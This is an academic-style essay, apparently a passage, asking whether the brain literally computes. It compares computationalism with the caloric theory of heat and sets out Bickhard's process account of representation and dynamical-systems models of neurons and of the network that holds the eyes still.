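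According to *Cognition Without Neural Representation* (2022), neuroscientists came to believe in neural representations by assuming that the properties of their models must literally exist in the brain. The belief could still be true even if it arose that way. On Shagrir's account of computation, a system without content doesn't compute, so anyone who accepts that account can't drop content and keep computation.

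### Reinterpreting computation as causal organisation

Ramsey and colleagues ask why physicists didn't conclude that caloric is kinetic energy and that earlier scientists had been wrong about some of its properties. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody says that the planets he described don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for deciding such cases. If the old and new things seem deeply different, as a springy fluid and the motion of molecules do, we say that the old one doesn't exist, but they admit that this is "a judgment call". Callendar judged differently when he said that entropy was caloric under another name.

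Chalmers's account allows a similar move for computation. On that account, a computational description specifies a system's causal organisation, so "ganglion cells compute" means that light at certain places affects their firing in a certain pattern. This claim is a working posit because the prediction that darkening place 5 will silence the off-centre cell at place 3 depends on it, and an experimenter could test it by changing the light.

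Egan takes a similar view of this example, writing that the mathematical description captures the causal organisation that enables an animal to detect edges. Kirchhoff objects that this confuses the description with the thing described. But both accept that the mathematics simplifies what happens in the cells. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether to call what it approximately describes "computing", which is a little like asking whether to call entropy "caloric".

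The choice of word matters more if people expect the old term to serve its old purposes. Caloric was used to explain what happens in calorimeters and in reversible engines, where we now use energy and entropy respectively. Defenders of the computational theory of mind have used computation to explain behaviour by inner steps, to explain how thoughts can be about things, and to say what is enough for having a mind. Causal organisation explains behaviour well, but if Horst is right, it doesn't explain how thoughts can be about things.

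Chalmers thinks it does the third, because he holds that any system with the same causal organisation as a mind would have a mind. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, replies that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't have that structure merely by computing. So reinterpreting computation may make the literal claim true without making the sufficiency claim more secure. It also makes the literal claim less ambitious, since things other than brains have a causal organisation.

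### A fluid and a kind of organisation

Bickhard's history of sciences replacing substances with processes gives little reason to expect that computation will be abandoned as caloric was, because computation is already a process. The history also has exceptions. For example, biologists who asked how parents pass on traits eventually found a substance, DNA.

In *The Interactivist Model*, Bickhard argues that even matter consists of processes, since quantum field theory describes fields that vary in certain ways and includes no tiny solid particles. This may be right, but it would make water a process too, and water exists. Physicists were wrong about caloric because nothing has the properties they gave it, not merely because they thought of it as a substance.

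Another difference is that a brain could be partly computational. If heat had been a fluid, both copper and water would have contained caloric. The network that keeps the eyes steady could have the organisation a computational model requires even if the processes behind a conversation or a change of mood did not. In this respect the reflex theory is a better comparison than caloric, because reflexes such as the knee jerk are real and the theory's mistake was to treat all behaviour as built out of them.

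### What would count as Joule's experiment?

Joule's measurements contradicted the conservation of heat, but it is less clear what measurement could contradict the claim that the mind is literally a computation. If recordings show that the cortex doesn't contain the logic gates that Marr and Hildreth proposed, a defender can say that the cortex performs some other computation. Physicists once defended the caloric theory similarly by saying that friction squeezed caloric out of metal.

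*Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* concludes that nobody can prove or refute computationalism without a deeper understanding of what it is for something physical to realise a computation. That is true of the bare statement that the brain computes, but specific accounts of computing make the claim testable. On Piccinini's account, for instance, evidence that what neurons do with signals depends on particular chemicals, in ways no other material could reproduce, would count against it.

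*The thermodynamic cost of fast thought* (2012) describes an attempt at a direct test. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information at temperature T must give off at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The paper considers fast, automatic thinking and leaves out slow deliberation. It reports that the result pointed to Landauer's principle, and takes this as a sign that learning by association works like a step-by-step computation, though it doesn't extend this to the mind as a whole.

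Landauer's limit applies to anything that erases information, whether or not it follows an algorithm, so agreement with the limit is weak evidence that a process computes. If a process gave off less heat than the limit requires for erasing a given number of bits, that would be more informative, because it would rule out any model in which the process erases that many. Defenders of the literal claim could still propose a computation that erases fewer.

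### Bickhard's process account

When physicists gave up caloric, they had thermodynamics to replace it. Bickhard offers a possible replacement for the view that the mind processes symbols with content, starting from the question of how anything can be mistaken.

Many philosophers have said that a brain state represents a table because it corresponds to the table, perhaps by being its effect. But the state is also an effect of the light in front of the eyes, the table as it was yesterday and the tree that the wood came from. This account also leaves no room for a representation to be wrong, because without the correspondence there is no representation. And it doesn't explain how an animal could discover its own mistakes, which it must do to learn from them.

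Bickhard's alternative begins with things that have to keep going to exist. A candle flame, unlike a rock, would soon go out in a sealed box. The flame helps to keep itself going by melting wax and drawing in fresh air. A bacterium does this more flexibly. It keeps swimming if it is heading towards more sugar, and if the sugar is getting thinner, it stops and tumbles before setting off again. Bickhard says that by carrying on, it anticipates that swimming this way will help to keep it alive. This anticipation can be false, since the bacterium also swims towards saccharin, and he thinks content first arises here.

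Others have tried to explain mistakes by evolution, saying for example that a kidney has the function of filtering blood because natural selection favoured kidneys that did so. Bickhard objects that if a lion suddenly came into existence, identical in every molecule to a lion in the zoo, its kidneys would have no function on this view, though they would filter blood just as well. He holds that a part's function depends on how it helps to keep the animal alive now.

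Bickhard can keep Marr and Hildreth's filter by separating contact from content. Suppose a process in a frog's visual system ends in state A when there is a fly and in state B when there isn't. This distinguishes two kinds of surroundings, but he says it doesn't yet represent anything. If state A also makes the frog ready to flick its tongue and eat, that readiness is about the surroundings and can turn out to be wrong. The filter could provide contact in the same way, because its output depends on where there is an edge.

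On Bickhard's account, seeing the edge as straight means anticipating what would happen if you moved your eyes along it. The edge falls on an irregular pattern of light receptors. If it is straight, the pattern stays the same as your eyes move, and if it curves, some receptors drop out and others come in. This view keeps the whole derivation of the edge filter but replaces the entries in Marr's list with expectations. The honeybee's learning rule fits even more easily, since it already describes how an expectation about nectar changes when it proves wrong.

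Bickhard can also keep some of the mathematics of automata. In *Inter- and En- activism* (2016), he recalls that he originally described an animal and its environment as two finite-state machines, each taking the other's outputs as its inputs. He later turned to dynamical systems because abstract machines can't capture timing. An automaton's table specifies that state B follows state A, but not how long the change takes.

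Models that store facts as sentences or labelled nodes would need more rebuilding. Bickhard sketches how an animal could represent a toy block by anticipating ways of looking at and handling it. To represent the number three, he imagines one process that tries everything three times before giving up, and a second that interacts with the first and can detect this. He says that covering language and reasoning will take much more work.

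The account also has a problem like the one it starts from. Swimming towards sugar helps a bacterium only if the water isn't poisonous or too hot. If the bacterium anticipates everything its success depends on, it is hard to say why its anticipation is about sugar in particular. Bickhard accepts that these conditions are only implicit. That may be enough for a bacterium, but a representation with the content "there is an edge here" is more specific.

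Still, like thermodynamics, his account explains why the older view seemed to work. Brain states do correspond to things in the world, and animals use them to form anticipations. If he is right, the older view mistakenly assumed that this correspondence was enough to give brain states content. But so far his account has mostly reinterpreted existing models, whereas thermodynamics also produced new quantitative results.

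### The dynamical approach

A dynamical model describes how a system's state changes over time, usually with differential equations. Luis Favela argues that neuroscientists are applying such models to the nervous system with growing success and uses the control of movement as the main example. Favela says this success encourages the stronger claim that neural systems are dynamical systems and that we can explain what they do without representations.

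Many existing models fit this approach with little change. Let x be the response of the on-centre cell at place 5, and let I₃, I₅ and I₇ be the light intensities at places 3, 5 and 7. A simple equation for the cell is

τ dx/dt = −x + (½I₅ − ¼I₃ − ¼I₇),

where τ sets how quickly it responds. In the original row, the expression in brackets is 25 − 2.5 − 12.5 = 10. If x starts at 0, it rises towards 10 and stays there, so the output of Marr and Hildreth's filter (with its sign reversed) is the value at which the cell settles. The equation adds something that the filter leaves out. If τ is 20 milliseconds, the response will have reached about 6.3 after 20 milliseconds.

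The network that holds the eyes still is an even better case. Suppose that each cell's activity would fade with a time constant of a tenth of a second on its own, and that the other cells replace a fraction w of what it loses. The total then fades with a time constant of

0.1/(1 − w) seconds.

If w is 0.9, this is only one second. For 20 seconds, w has to be 0.995. The dynamical description shows how precisely the cells must balance one another and why slightly weaker connections would let the eyes drift.

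But the network still adds up eye movements. Chalmers could say that it computes because of its causal organisation, and Shagrir because its states represent velocity and position. The equations alone don't show that either is wrong. The dynamical approach does conflict with the claim that the brain works in separate steps, like a Turing machine.

It is also less clear how the approach would replace models of planning and reasoning. One could write differential equations for a network that finds the best order for ten errands. But to explain why the network produced that order, we would probably still have to mention the errands and the distances between them, which would bring back much of the computational model.

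The claim that the brain is literally a dynamical system is safer than the claim that it literally computes, but mainly because so many things are dynamical systems, including planets, pendulums and cooling cups of coffee. As with computation on the looser accounts, the general claim is informative only when someone adds which equations the brain follows or what it must do without.
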